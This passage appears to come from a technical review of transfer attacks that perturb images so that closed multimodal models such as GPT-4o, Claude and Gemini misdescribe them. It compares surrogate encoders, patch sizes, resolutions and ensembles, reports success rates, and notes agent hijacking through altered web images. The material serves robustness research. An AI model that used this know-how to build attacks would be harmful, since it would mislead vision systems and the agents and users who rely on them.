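With $K=10$, for example, a similarity of 0.02 becomes 0.17. Zhao and colleagues measured a rise from near zero to about 0.2, but their method also steadies the intended picture, which should contribute. When they removed the averaging, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. With 100 pairs of images, neither fall is much larger than sampling error could produce, but scores on the stricter keyword measures also fell on both models.

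*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that the part of the gradient peculiar to one surrogate lies mainly in the high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail rather than broad structure. Its method, FRA-Attack, splits each gradient into frequencies and weakens the higher ones before using the gradient to change the picture.

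Across six models, the best filter raised average success from 63% to 69%, but the strongest filter lowered it to 54%. Evidently, only some of the fine detail in a gradient helps the attack transfer.

Neither paper measures gradient stability for each patch size. The same small shift moves a larger share of the pixels out of a small patch than out of a large one, so encoders with small patches probably have less stable gradients. The attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini show that B/32 is not the best surrogate for every target, as it would be if stability mattered most.

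### Removing one encoder from M-Attack

Li and colleagues removed each of M-Attack's three encoders in turn and attacked three commercial models with the remaining two. The attack success rates were:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, B/16 and g/14 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| B/16 and g/14 (without B/32) | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| B/32 and g/14 (without B/16) | 85% | 76% | 17% |
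| B/32 and B/16 (without g/14) | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Removing g/14 weakened the attack by far the most on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. On Claude 3.5, the attack almost stopped working without B/32, while removing either of the other encoders lowered its success by nine points, which could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues attribute g/14's advantage to its small patches, but g/14 also differs from the other encoders in size and training data. Patch size alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. B/32 paired with g/14 did 19 points better on GPT-4o and 37 points better on Gemini 2.0 than B/32 paired with B/16, although g/14's patches are only two pixels narrower than B/16's.

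Patch size is a stronger explanation for B/32's effect on Claude. Replacing B/16 with B/32 alongside g/14 raised success on Claude 3.5 from 3% to 17%, and these two OpenAI encoders differ mainly in patch size. The same replacement lowered success by six points on GPT-4o and five on Gemini 2.0, both within sampling error.

The keyword results on Claude show the same pattern. With all three encoders, at least a quarter of the keywords matched for 24% of the pictures. That share was 6% without B/32, 23% without B/16 and 18% without g/14.

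### Pairs of encoders with the same patch size

While choosing the ensemble for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues tested four pairs of encoders, with both encoders in a pair using the same patch size. The table adds each pair's total number of image-encoder parameters.

| Pair | Patch size | Parameters (millions) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/32 and LAION B/32 | 32 | 176 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
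| OpenAI B/16 and LAION B/16 | 16 | 172 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| L/14 and bigG/14 | 14 | 2,149 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| DINOv2 S and DINOv2 B | 14 | about 107 | 91% | 5% | 81% |

The 32-pixel and 16-pixel pairs give the cleanest published comparison of patch sizes in attacks on commercial models. Each pair contains one OpenAI encoder and one LAION encoder of the same size class. According to their names, the two LAION encoders were also trained on the same number of samples, 34 billion, in batches of similar size.

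Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered success by 17 points on GPT-4o and 32 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raised it by 54 points on Claude 3.7. All three changes are more than three times their standard errors. The keyword matching rates moved in the same directions at every level. For example, the share of pictures with at least half the keywords matched rose from 10% to 29% on Claude and fell from 59% to 37% on Gemini.

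The other two pairs help separate the effect of patch size from that of parameter count. L/14 and bigG/14 together have more than twelve times as many parameters as the two B/16 encoders, but the two pairs' results on GPT-4o and Gemini were within two points of each other. On Claude 3.7, the larger pair did worse. The DINOv2 pair is smaller than any of the CLIP pairs and Meta trained it without captions, yet it also succeeded about 5% of the time on Claude. Small patches are the only obvious property shared by the three pairs with low success on Claude.

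For Claude 3.7, patch size mattered far more than the number of parameters. The evidence is less complete for GPT-4o and Gemini because the pairs with small patches were already close to 100%, leaving little room for a larger encoder to do better. At the strictest keyword level, where there is more room, the pair with bigG/14 beat the B/16 pair by 24% to 21% on GPT-4o and by 23% to 15% on Gemini, but neither gap is reliable with 100 images.

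These results show that two B/16 encoders can do very well on GPT-4o and Gemini without a large encoder or a 14-pixel patch, provided that LAION trained one of them. When Li and colleagues removed g/14 in the earlier test, they removed their only LAION-trained encoder. Its training, or the variety that a second source of training adds, may therefore explain more of g/14's contribution than its patch size or parameter count. This is an inference across two experiments that used different versions of the attack and different Gemini models. The B/32 encoder that remained without g/14 may also have weakened the attack on Gemini.

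All the encoders with 32-pixel patches in these tests are base size, so it is unknown whether a large one would do even better on Claude 3.7. The tests also include no patch sizes between 16 and 32 pixels, and success could change gradually or abruptly across that range. Zhao and colleagues did not publish results for each of the four CLIP base encoders alone with this attack, so one encoder in a pair might account for most of the pair's success.

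An attacker can also combine patch sizes. A mixture of all four base encoders reached 99% on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the better pair's result on each model.

### Why Claude might respond to larger patches

Li and colleagues suggest that Claude prioritizes consistent overall content, while GPT-4o and Gemini respond more strongly to detail. By this explanation, B/32 helps against Claude because it supplies the broad structure of the target image.

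Their test of crop sizes offers some support. When each crop covered only 10% to 40% of the picture's area, the success rate on Claude 3.5 was 0%, compared with 26% for the larger crops M-Attack normally uses. The rate fell by a smaller proportion on the other models, from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 63% on Gemini 2.0. Once M-Attack enlarges such a small crop to full size, a 32-pixel patch covers a region only about 10 to 20 pixels wide in the altered picture, so B/32 loses much of what distinguishes it from B/16. But small crops weakened the attack on every model, and Claude's success rate was already the lowest with the larger crops.

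Another piece of evidence from Li and colleagues is doubtful. In an appendix, they say that Claude 3.5 was easier to mislead when they cropped the altered picture but kept the intended picture whole. In the main text, however, they report that cropping both pictures worked better on Claude, by an insignificant margin.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has tested Claude's response to broad structure separately from the choice of encoder. A researcher could blur the perturbations from B/16, or strip the fine detail from those made with B/32, and then compare the results on Claude and GPT-4o. FRA-Attack comes closest to such a test. If Claude relied unusually heavily on broad structure, weakening the high frequencies in the gradient should have helped most on Claude. Yuan and colleagues compared their full method with a version that lacked the filter, using 1,000 pairs of images:

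| Version of FRA-Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| With the gradient filter | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |

The filter helped slightly more on GPT-5.4 than on Claude, so its benefit isn't specific to Claude. This is only weak evidence against Li and colleagues' claim, because Claude Opus 4.6 may process images differently from Claude 3.5. The filter also acts on the gradients of all three surrogates and doesn't remove fine detail from the final image.

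FRA-Attack has a second component that emphasises "high-frequency" features. Here the term refers to how the encoder's vectors vary from one patch to the next, so the component does not conflict with the filter, which acts on pixels. Emphasising this variation brings out the main object against a uniform background. The component raised success by 5.8 points on GPT-5.4, 2.8 on Claude and 2.7 on Gemini, so stronger matching of local features helped on Claude too, though perhaps less than on GPT-5.4.

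A rival explanation is that Anthropic's software changes pictures before they reach the encoder. Shrinking, smoothing or compressing a picture would destroy fine texture and leave the broad patterns from B/32. Claude would then appear more sensitive to broad patterns even if its encoder could use fine texture.

Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence on compression. They applied JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail, to pictures altered with their final four-encoder ensemble. The attack's success rate went from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o, from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7 and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. The lack of any loss on Claude would be expected if Anthropic's software had already removed the detail that JPEG discards. However, an encoder that makes little use of fine detail would give the same result, and success on GPT-4o also barely fell. Two of the four surrogates were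 also B/32 encoders, so the attack on Claude may have relied on broad patterns from the start.

They also tried DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. At the milder of two settings, success fell to 72% on GPT-4o, 20% on Claude 3.7 and 56% on Gemini 2.5. The attack on Claude lost the largest share of its successes, which is some evidence that it does not depend only on broad patterns, since those might be expected to survive this treatment relatively well. The comparison is not decisive, because an attack that starts at 99% may weaken considerably before its success rate drops. Neither test involved resizing, the kind of preprocessing most likely to interact with the patch grid.

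Claude 3.7's encoder might also have had large patches, or something equivalent. The open B/32 encoders are hard to mislead with attacks built on encoders with smaller patches and much easier to mislead with attacks built on each other, and Claude 3.7 showed the same pattern. This explanation doesn't require the encoder to favor broad content more than its patch grid already makes it. It is at least as plausible as Li and colleagues' account, but the design of Claude's encoder is secret.

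Later Claude models may not share this resistance, whatever its cause. Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack with its original three encoders, but counted a success only when the similarity rating exceeded 0.5 instead of the original 0.3. The attack succeeded most often on Claude 4.6 (43%), followed by Gemini 3.1 (38%) and GPT-5.4 (29%).

Yuan and colleagues tested B/16 as the only surrogate under the same stricter rule. FRA-Attack succeeded 23% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 6% on GPT-5.4. With M-Attack-V2, the rates were 13%, 7% and 7%. B/16 alone therefore worked no worse on Claude Opus 4.6 than on the other two models, whereas the B/16 pair had worked worse on Claude 3.7 than on its competitors. Yuan and colleagues did not test B/32 alone, so 32-pixel patches might still work better than 16-pixel ones on newer Claude models.

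## Input resolution

The 14 in "L/14" is the side length of a patch in pixels, measured on the resized picture. The patch's size on the original also depends on how much the software enlarged or shrank the picture.

A transfer attack involves three resolutions. Write $S$ for the side of the altered picture, $R$ for the surrogate's input resolution and $T$ for the side at which the target reads the picture, after any resizing by the provider. For square pictures and patches of side $p$, the surrogate's number of patches $N$ and patch footprint $F$ are

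$$N=\left(\frac{R}{p}\right)^2,\qquad F=\frac{pS}{R}.$$

| Surrogate | Input resolution (pixels) | Number of patches | Footprint on a 224-pixel picture | Footprint on a 1,024-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 224 | 49 | 32 | 146 |
| CLIP B/16 | 224 | 196 | 16 | 73 |
| CLIP L/14 | 224 | 256 | 14 | 64 |
| CLIP L/14 at 336 | 336 | 576 | 9.3 | 43 |
| SigLIP So400m | 384 | 729 | 8.2 | 37 |

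So400m has 27 × 27 patches because 384 is not a multiple of 14 and the encoder ignores the narrow strip left over.

A surrogate patch is $pT/R$ pixels wide on the target's copy of the picture. If the provider does not resize the picture, $T = S$. If the provider resizes every picture to one fixed size, the width depends only on the surrogate, not on the size of the attacker's original picture.

### Higher resolution compared with smaller patches

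Moving from the 224-pixel to the 336-pixel version of L/14 has much the same geometric effect as cutting the patch size by a third. The surrogate gets more patches, each covering less of the original image, so an attack can place content more precisely.

The two changes give the encoder's first layer different input, because enlarging a picture adds pixels but no information. When a 224-pixel original is enlarged to 336 pixels, each patch still contains 588 numbers, but they derive from only about 9.3 × 9.3 × 3 ≈ 261 original values, plus a few from neighbouring patches.

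This matters more for B/32, whose first layer reduces 3,072 numbers to 768. If B/32 were run on pictures enlarged from 224 to 448 pixels, it would have 196 patches, as B/16 does, each covering 16 by 16 original pixels. Each patch would depend on only about 768 original values, so the first layer could keep much more of the original detail. But objects would also be twice as large relative to the patches as they were in training, and the features B/32 had learned might no longer fit them. OpenAI gave L/14 extra training at 336 pixels, presumably for this reason.

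Resizing also changes the gradient. If a matrix $A$ represents the resizing, the gradient on the original pixels is $A^{\top}$ times the gradient on the resized ones. When an image is enlarged, the gradient on each original pixel is a weighted sum of the gradients on several enlarged pixels, so some of the finest variation cancels. When a large image is shrunk by averaging neighbouring pixels, the attack can add only patterns broad enough to survive the averaging. If the resizing instead samples a few pixels and skips the rest, the attack changes only the sampled pixels, and the change may barely affect a target that resizes the image differently.

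M-Attack's random crops narrow the difference between low- and high-resolution surrogates. A crop with half the picture's area has 71% of its width, so enlarging it to full size reduces the patch footprint of the 224-pixel L/14 from 14 to 9.9 pixels, close to the 9.3 of the 336-pixel version. A high-resolution surrogate may therefore add less to an attack that uses crops than to one without them.

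### L/14 at 224 and 336 pixels

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an older study of AI agents that browse websites, tested both versions of L/14 against GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with vision. One attack altered a picture so that its CLIP embedding moved towards a chosen text, such as "a blue boat", and away from a text describing the original. The attack counted as a success if GPT-4V wrote a caption equivalent to the chosen text. The budget was about 16.

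They normally computed the perturbation on a picture 180 pixels wide. The footprints below assume that they did so in these tests too.

| Surrogate | Footprint (pixels) | Success on GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 25.7 | 9% |
| B/16 | 12.9 | 23% |
| L/14 | 11.3 | 20% |
| L/14 at 336 | 7.5 | 31% |
| All four | — | 71% |

The 336-pixel version of L/14 did 11 points better than the 224-pixel version. This is the most direct evidence that a higher surrogate resolution helps, since the two encoders differ in little else. The gap is about 2.5 times its standard error if the test covered 200 pictures, one for each of the study's tasks, and would be less reliable if it covered fewer.

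Footprint fits the whole set of results better than parameter count does. B/16 and L/14 have similar footprints and similar success rates, although L/14 has three and a half times as many parameters. B/32 has the largest footprint and did worst. This is consistent with the later finding that a pair of B/32 encoders did worse on GPT-4o than pairs with smaller patches.

The result may not carry over to current attacks. Wu and colleagues aimed at a text rather than an image, did not use M-Attack's crop matching, and tested only one target in this comparison. The 336-pixel version's extra training could also explain part of its lead.

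No published study appears to repeat the comparison with a current attack on a current commercial model. All the surrogates in M-Attack and in M-Attack-V2's main ensemble take 224-pixel images, so those attacks reached their high success rates without a high-resolution encoder. Zhao and colleagues improved their results on the GPT-6 models by adding DINOv2 B and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model, but they do not report InternVL3-1B's input resolution. It may be higher than that of their CLIP encoders, which could account for part of the gain. SigLIP would allow a comparison across more resolutions, because Google released its base-size encoder at 224, 384 and 512 pixels with the same patch size. No published study seems to have tested these versions as surrogates against a commercial model.

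### The resolution at which the attack computes the perturbation

Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the picture on which they computed the perturbation. Lower resolutions gave higher success on GPT-4V, and they describe using 180 pixels as essential to the attack. An attack could benefit from both a small picture and the 336-pixel surrogate, because the two have different effects. A surrogate with a high input resolution applies a finer patch grid to the picture, whereas a small picture limits how much fine detail the perturbation can contain.

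The proposed explanation is overfitting. A larger image gives the attack more values to adjust, and so more ways to exploit quirks of the surrogates. A 180 × 180 colour image has 97,200 adjustable values, compared with 150,528 at 224 × 224 and 338,688 at 336 × 336.

The loss of fine detail is another possible explanation. A picture 180 pixels wide can hold at most 90 light-dark cycles across. Enlarging it to 720 pixels gives even its finest stripes a wavelength of 8 pixels, so they are likely to survive further processing. Lowering the resolution removes both adjustable values and fine patterns, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Allowing changes to only a random subset of pixels in a larger picture would reduce the number of adjustable values while still permitting fine patterns.

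Later work on commercial targets has mostly kept this resolution. Li and colleagues resized their images to 224 pixels, and *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did the same. Reducing the resolution to 180 pixels might help M-Attack-V2 less than it helped the 2024 attack, because M-Attack-V2 already weakens fine patterns by averaging gradients over crops.

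Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, kept the full resolution but made broad patterns easier to produce. They built each perturbation as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to a full 224 × 224 grid, and adjusted all the layers at once. The full grid could express any perturbation on its own, so the extra layers only change which one the attack reaches.

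To see why, let $A_r$ be the operation that enlarges a layer of side $r$ to full size, and let $g$ be the gradient on the full picture. A simple step of size $\eta$ on every layer changes the picture by

$$\Delta x=\eta\sum_{r=1}^{224}A_rA_r^{\top}g.$$

A pattern with $k$ cycles across the picture needs a layer at least $2k$ pixels wide. A broad pattern with 4 cycles therefore fits into 217 of the 224 layers, but one with 100 cycles fits into only 25. Each value in a coarse layer also collects the gradient from a large block of pixels. Both effects make the perturbation's broad patterns grow fastest.

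Fort and Lakshminarayanan illustrate the difference with pictures optimised towards a text about the University of Cambridge. When they used only the full grid, the result looked like noise. Adding random pixel noise during optimisation brought out a hint of structure, and small random shifts produced recognisable buildings. Adding the other layers made the whole picture easy to interpret.

They also used the method to make GPT-4, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3 and Bing misdescribe pictures. In one example, a turtle was described as a cannon. They give examples but no success rate, and they did not measure transfer with and without the coarse layers. The random shifts alone had already made the buildings recognisable, so the layers may not account for most of the transfer.

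### How commercial services resize pictures

Shrinking a picture by a factor of $k$ removes stripes with a wavelength below about $2k$ original pixels, if the software averages properly. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel picture takes up 35,344 patches in GPT-5.6 at the "original" detail setting and 2,500 at "high". The "original" grid is 188 × 188, which implies patches 32 pixels wide. The "high" grid is 50 × 50, so the resized picture is at most 1,600 pixels wide. The picture has therefore shrunk by a factor of at least 3.75, which removes stripes with a wavelength below about 7.5 original pixels.

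An attack computed on a low-resolution surrogate would lose little in that process. A 224-pixel surrogate can respond to at most 112 cycles across the picture, or one cycle every 54 pixels in a 6,000-pixel photograph. As a rough rule, $T$ must be smaller than both $S$ and $R$ for the target to discard detail that the surrogate used.

The altered pictures in the M-Attack experiments are too small for most of these limits to matter. Anthropic's older documentation stated that it shrank pictures with a long edge over 1,568 pixels or more than roughly 1,600 tokens, the units a model processes. A 224-pixel picture is far below both limits. Shrinking by Anthropic's service therefore probably does not explain why Claude 3.7 resisted attacks from encoders with small patches, although Claude's own encoder could still discard detail. Anthropic also warned that pictures under 200 pixels on any edge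 might reduce performance, so the pictures in these experiments are close to the smallest it recommended.

Anthropic's current documentation includes code that returns pictures within the limits at their original size. Anthropic counts one token for each 28 × 28 block of pixels and pads the bottom and right edges to a multiple of 28. Since 224 is 8 × 28, a 224-pixel picture needs no padding and becomes 64 tokens. OpenAI also says its calculator's resizing rules do not enlarge smaller pictures. With 32-pixel patches, a 224-pixel picture would form a 7 × 7 grid, the same as in CLIP B/32.

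These units do not reveal the patch size of the secret encoders, because an encoder with 14-pixel patches that merged its output vectors in groups of four would also produce one token for every 28 × 28 pixels. OpenAI's preprocessing depends on both the model and the detail setting, so the resizing can vary between two tests of the same picture.

Some services enlarge small pictures. In an AWS example, Amazon's Nova model receives an 800 × 400 picture at about 900 × 450. This resizing preserves most of a perturbation but stretches it by an eighth and shifts it relative to the target's patch grid.

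### Tiling and pictures inside screenshots

Other systems cut images into tiles before encoding them. A developer quoted OpenAI's rules for GPT-4V in the forum thread *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*. At high detail, the software fitted the image within a 2,048-pixel square, then scaled its shortest side to 768 pixels and cut the result into 512-pixel tiles. At low detail, the model received a single 512-pixel version.

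Read literally, the high-detail rule would have enlarged a 224-pixel picture to 768 pixels and placed a tile boundary two-thirds of the way across it. An object straddling the boundary would have reached the encoder in pieces. M-Attack's overlapping crops should help it handle this splitting, but nobody has tested whether they do.

Cohere splits images into 512-pixel tiles and adds a 512-pixel preview of the whole image. In its example, a 10,000 × 20,000-pixel image shrinks to 1,024 × 2,048, which fills eight tiles. The model therefore receives the content at two scales, and a perturbation that works in the preview may not work in the tiles.

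Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V an altered picture at different sizes, found that size made little difference, and concluded that the attack withstood rescaling. OpenAI's preprocessing may explain part of this result. If it resized most pictures to the same size, it would have removed much of the experiment's variation in size.

Size mattered more when the altered picture was only part of what the model received. In a separate test, a model received one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank background and had to pick the one that matched the attacker's caption. The second column below applies GPT-4V's shrinking rule, assuming the screenshots were square and the software did not enlarge the small ones.

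| Picture and screenshot width (pixels) | Picture width after resizing | Success without other text | Success with text describing the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 in 512 | 256 | 55% | 38% |
| 128 in 512 | 128 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 96 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 2,048 | 48 | 29% | 13% |

Without the extra text, success falls steadily as the width at which the picture would reach the model decreases. The lowest figure, 29%, is close to the 25% expected by chance. With the text, a 256-pixel picture in a large screenshot did better than a 128-pixel picture in a small one, so the final width cannot explain all the variation in success.

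On realistic web pages, where the altered picture took up less than 5% of the pixels, the attack made a GPT-4o agent carry out the attacker's goal 10% of the time, or 19% when the agent also used captions GPT-4o had written for the pictures. An attack that works on a whole picture may therefore be much weaker when the same picture is a small part of a screen.

### JPEG compression and purification

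Tests with JPEG and DiffPure provide indirect evidence about fine detail. JPEG usually stores the finest patterns in each 8 × 8 pixel block least precisely, while DiffPure also erases broader patterns as more noise is added.

For M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues also recorded keyword matches and tried a stronger DiffPure setting. Each cell gives the ASR, then the share of images for which every keyword matched.

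| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 40% | 67% / 11% | 97% / 22% |
| JPEG | 97% / 20% | 68% / 9% | 82% / 18% |
| Milder DiffPure | 72% / 15% | 20% / 4% | 56% / 6% |
| Stronger DiffPure | 7% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 8% / 1% |

On GPT-4o, JPEG compression barely changed the ASR but halved the share of complete keyword matches, a drop of about three standard errors. The theme of the intended scene survived compression better than its details, which suggests that fine patterns carry much of the extra detail. The share of complete matches did not change reliably on Gemini 2.5 or Claude 3.7, but on Claude it started at only 11%, so it had little room to fall.

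Under the milder DiffPure setting, the original M-Attack kept an ASR of 43% on GPT-4o, 10% on Claude and 32% on Gemini, well below the figures for M-Attack-V2. The newer attack averages gradients over crops and uses two B/32 encoders, both of which should favour broad patterns that withstand added noise, but it is also stronger in general. The choice of surrogates can also affect resistance to purification, since Liu and colleagues raised success against a DiffPure-protected image classifier by more than 30 points by adding surrogates.

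Results under the stronger DiffPure setting provide little evidence about resolution. Zhao and colleagues note that this setting nearly regenerates the image, so it removes patterns of every size. Even the JPEG results do not show which surrogate resolution is best, because compression removes detail after the attack has finished. An attack computed without that detail could have used its pixel budget differently.

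### An experiment that would isolate resolution

A controlled test would run a current attack with each version of L/14 as the only surrogate, using the same pictures, budget and targets. It would also vary the size of the altered picture, which would give four combinations:

| Surrogate | Footprint on a 224-pixel picture | Footprint on a 336-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|
| L/14 at 224 | 14 pixels | 21 pixels |
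| L/14 at 336 | 9.3 pixels | 14 pixels |

Two of these combinations have the same 14-pixel footprint. If that footprint determines transfer, they should succeed about equally often on a target that leaves pictures of both sizes unchanged. If the number of patches across the picture matters instead, each surrogate should do about equally well at both picture sizes, but results should differ between surrogates.

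Running the 336-pixel version on 224-pixel inputs, with its position vectors adjusted to the smaller grid, would help separate the effect of resolution from that of its extra training. Repeating the test without random crops would show how much of the benefit of a finer grid cropping already provides. The usual 100 pairs of images would be too few. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% four times out of five would require nearly 400 pairs for each combination if the samples were independent, though testing the same pairs in every combination could reduce that number.

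## Number and variety of surrogate encoders

In Wu and colleagues' test on GPT-4V, attacks using any one of four OpenAI encoders succeeded no more than 31% of the time, while attacks using all four succeeded 71% of the time. OpenAI had trained the four encoders on the same captioned images with the same loss, but they differed in size, patch size and input resolution. The improvement could have come from using more encoders or from the differences between them.

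If an attack improves with the number of surrogate encoders, an attacker can keep downloading more of the same kind. If it improves with their variety instead, a few well-chosen encoders might work as well as dozens, and the attacker is limited by how many open encoders really differ from one another.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that the gradient on encoder $i$ is $\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a direction that also works on the target and $\xi_i$ is a remainder that does not. Each remainder has an average squared length of $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. When the attack averages the gradients of $m$ encoders, $\mu$ survives unchanged. The remainders contribute $m$ squared terms and $m(m-1)$ cross terms, all divided by $m^2$, so the variance of the average is

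$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{r(m-1)}{m}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues derive the same expression, as an upper bound, for averaging over random crops of a picture. Applied to encoders, it gives these values as multiples of $\sigma^2$:

| Number of encoders | Similar encoders ($r=0.8$) | Different encoders ($r=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
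| 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

If the encoders have a correlation of 0.8, the variance stays above 0.8 however many are averaged. With a correlation of 0.3, two encoders are enough to bring it below 0.8. If each remainder is three times as long as $\mu$, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the useful direction is 0.32 for one encoder, 0.34 for four with a correlation of 0.8, and 0.44 for four with a correlation of 0.3.

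These correlations are invented for illustration, and none of the studies below measures them. The formula also assumes that every encoder contributes the same $\mu$, which is optimistic. A network trained only on X-rays would differ greatly from CLIP but would probably add little that transfers to GPT or Claude. Variety should help only among encoders that each share something with the target.

### Sixty-four image classifiers

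Liu and colleagues studied how success grows with the number of surrogates, $T$. They collected 64 ordinary image classifiers, drew ensembles of 1 to 64 from them at random, and tried to make seven other classifiers label a picture as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. With a budget of 8, the success rates roughly followed

$$\mathrm{ASR}=a\log T+C.$$

Every doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The slope $a$ depends on the target, and $C$ depends on both the target and the details of the attack. The curves typically differ from the measured success rates by about five or six points. The law must fail for large enough ensembles, because success cannot exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues cut the budget to 2 to keep success rates below 100%.

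They also prove a theorem about large ensembles. If the surrogates are drawn independently from the population of models to be fooled, the gap between the attack's loss on that population and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. They say that their surrogates do not meet this assumption, since all are open models trained on ImageNet, and that the theorem only suggests that the attack should converge. The theorem also does not predict the logarithmic curve, because a logarithm keeps rising, while a gap that shrinks as $1/T$ closes quickly and then levels off.

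The assumption is even less plausible for commercial targets, because open encoders share training data and designs that a company may not use. Averaging over more open encoders cannot remove what they all have in common.

The experiment also does not separate the number of surrogates from their variety. The 64 classifiers belong to 26 named families, including eight RegNets, seven VGG networks and five ResNets. A random draw of eight contains about seven families on average, and the full set contains all 26, so variety grew with ensemble size. Comparing an ensemble of the eight RegNets with one of eight classifiers from different families in the same pool would have tested the effect of variety directly. Liu and colleagues note that results for small ensembles varied widely with the models drawn, so the choice of models clearly mattered.

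Liu and colleagues found that large ensembles caused a problem they call gradient conflict. With MI-FGSM, a common attack that averages gradients directly, the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew to 30 models, and the optimisation stalled. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in largely random directions and cancel out. An average of 30 unrelated gradients of equal length would be about 18% as long as one of them.

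Some cancellation between the models' gradients is useful because it removes what is peculiar to each model, but if the models share too little, almost nothing is left. Success with MI-FGSM rose as models were added, but it rose faster with two methods designed to reconcile the gradients, and Liu and colleagues found the logarithmic pattern only with methods of that kind. Very different encoders could make the gradients conflict more, so variety may also have a drawback.

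### Twelve CLIP encoders against commercial models

Liu and colleagues then replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP-style encoders and attacked commercial models. Seven of the 12 were trained on LAION-2B and three on DataComp, another open collection of captioned web images. The other two were OpenAI's L/14 and Google's SigLIP So400m. The 12 encoders ranged in size from base to bigG/14, and one was a convolutional network.

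Larger ensembles again succeeded more often. These tests used a budget of 8 and counted an attack as a failure if the target's description mentioned noise or poor image quality. With all 12 encoders, a budget of 16 and a looser rule that required only a mention of the intended object, the average success rate over the five objects was 86% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

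The figure for Claude is higher than M-Attack's success rate on Claude 3.5, which was below 30% with three encoders, but naming one object is easier than matching the theme of a whole picture. The choice of object also made a large difference. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with "cat" and 52% with "car". Two of the 12 encoders had 32-pixel patches, which may have helped on Claude regardless of how many other encoders were used.

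Many of the 12 encoders were trained on LAION-2B, but Liu and colleagues did not compare a set of only LAION encoders with a mixed set of the same size. The rise in success could therefore come from more encoders, more sources of training data, or a better chance of including one especially good surrogate.

### Sampling from a pool of encoders

Huang and colleagues introduced X-Transfer, which, like UnivIntruder, produces a universal perturbation. It draws on a pool of many encoders but attacks only a quarter of them at each step, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least while still trying those it has seldom used.

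Huang and colleagues built pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and tested the patterns, with a budget of 12, on nine other CLIP-style encoders. The untargeted columns below give the share of the encoders' normal performance that the attack removed. The targeted column gives the share of pictures that the encoders matched to a text the attacker chose.

| Encoders in the pool | Untargeted, classification | Untargeted, finding the right caption | Targeted, classification |
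|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | — |
| 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 80.4% |

Going from one encoder to 16 added 21 points in untargeted classification, or about five per doubling. Doubling again to 32 added 4.4 points, and the last doubling added 2.0. Returns therefore diminished faster than under a logarithmic law, which would predict the same gain from each doubling.

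The encoder lists in the appendix suggest that one reason is the limited variety of the encoders added to the larger pool. The pool of 16 had four encoders from each of four architectures, trained on a wide range of data. The pool of 32 added mostly base and large vision transformers, and it includes three pairs of near-copies that differ only in whether LAION-400M training stopped after 31 or 32 passes through the data.

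However, the pools differed in the kinds of encoders they contained as well as the number. SigLIP So400m appears only in the pools of 32 and 64, and one of the nine test encoders was a smaller SigLIP model, so part of the gain from 16 to 32 may come from adding So400m. The pool of 64 also added much larger encoders, such as H/14 and bigG/14, and several new architectures, but the gain was only two points.

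Huang and colleagues also compared X-Transfer with attacks that used the same encoders at every step. These encoders were selected from the pool of 16, evenly across the four architectures. Success rose with the number selected and was highest with all 16. X-Transfer came close to that result with only one encoder per step, and it took 0.3 GPU days, compared with 8.0 for using all 16 at every step. The number of different encoders used over the whole run therefore seems to matter more than the number used at each step.

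The rule for choosing encoders made less difference. When Huang and colleagues chose encoders at random from the pool of 16, average success was 66.9%, 2.3 points below the standard version. They describe the random results as significantly poorer and credit the selection rule for the method's success, but random selection still achieved nearly 90% of the standard version's gain over a single encoder.

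More encoders do not help every attack. When Huang and colleagues combined the pool of 16 encoders with the loss function of an earlier method, ETU, average success was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% that ETU achieved with one encoder. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions used different surrogates and training pictures, but the result still differs greatly from the 21-point gain from X-Transfer's own loss.

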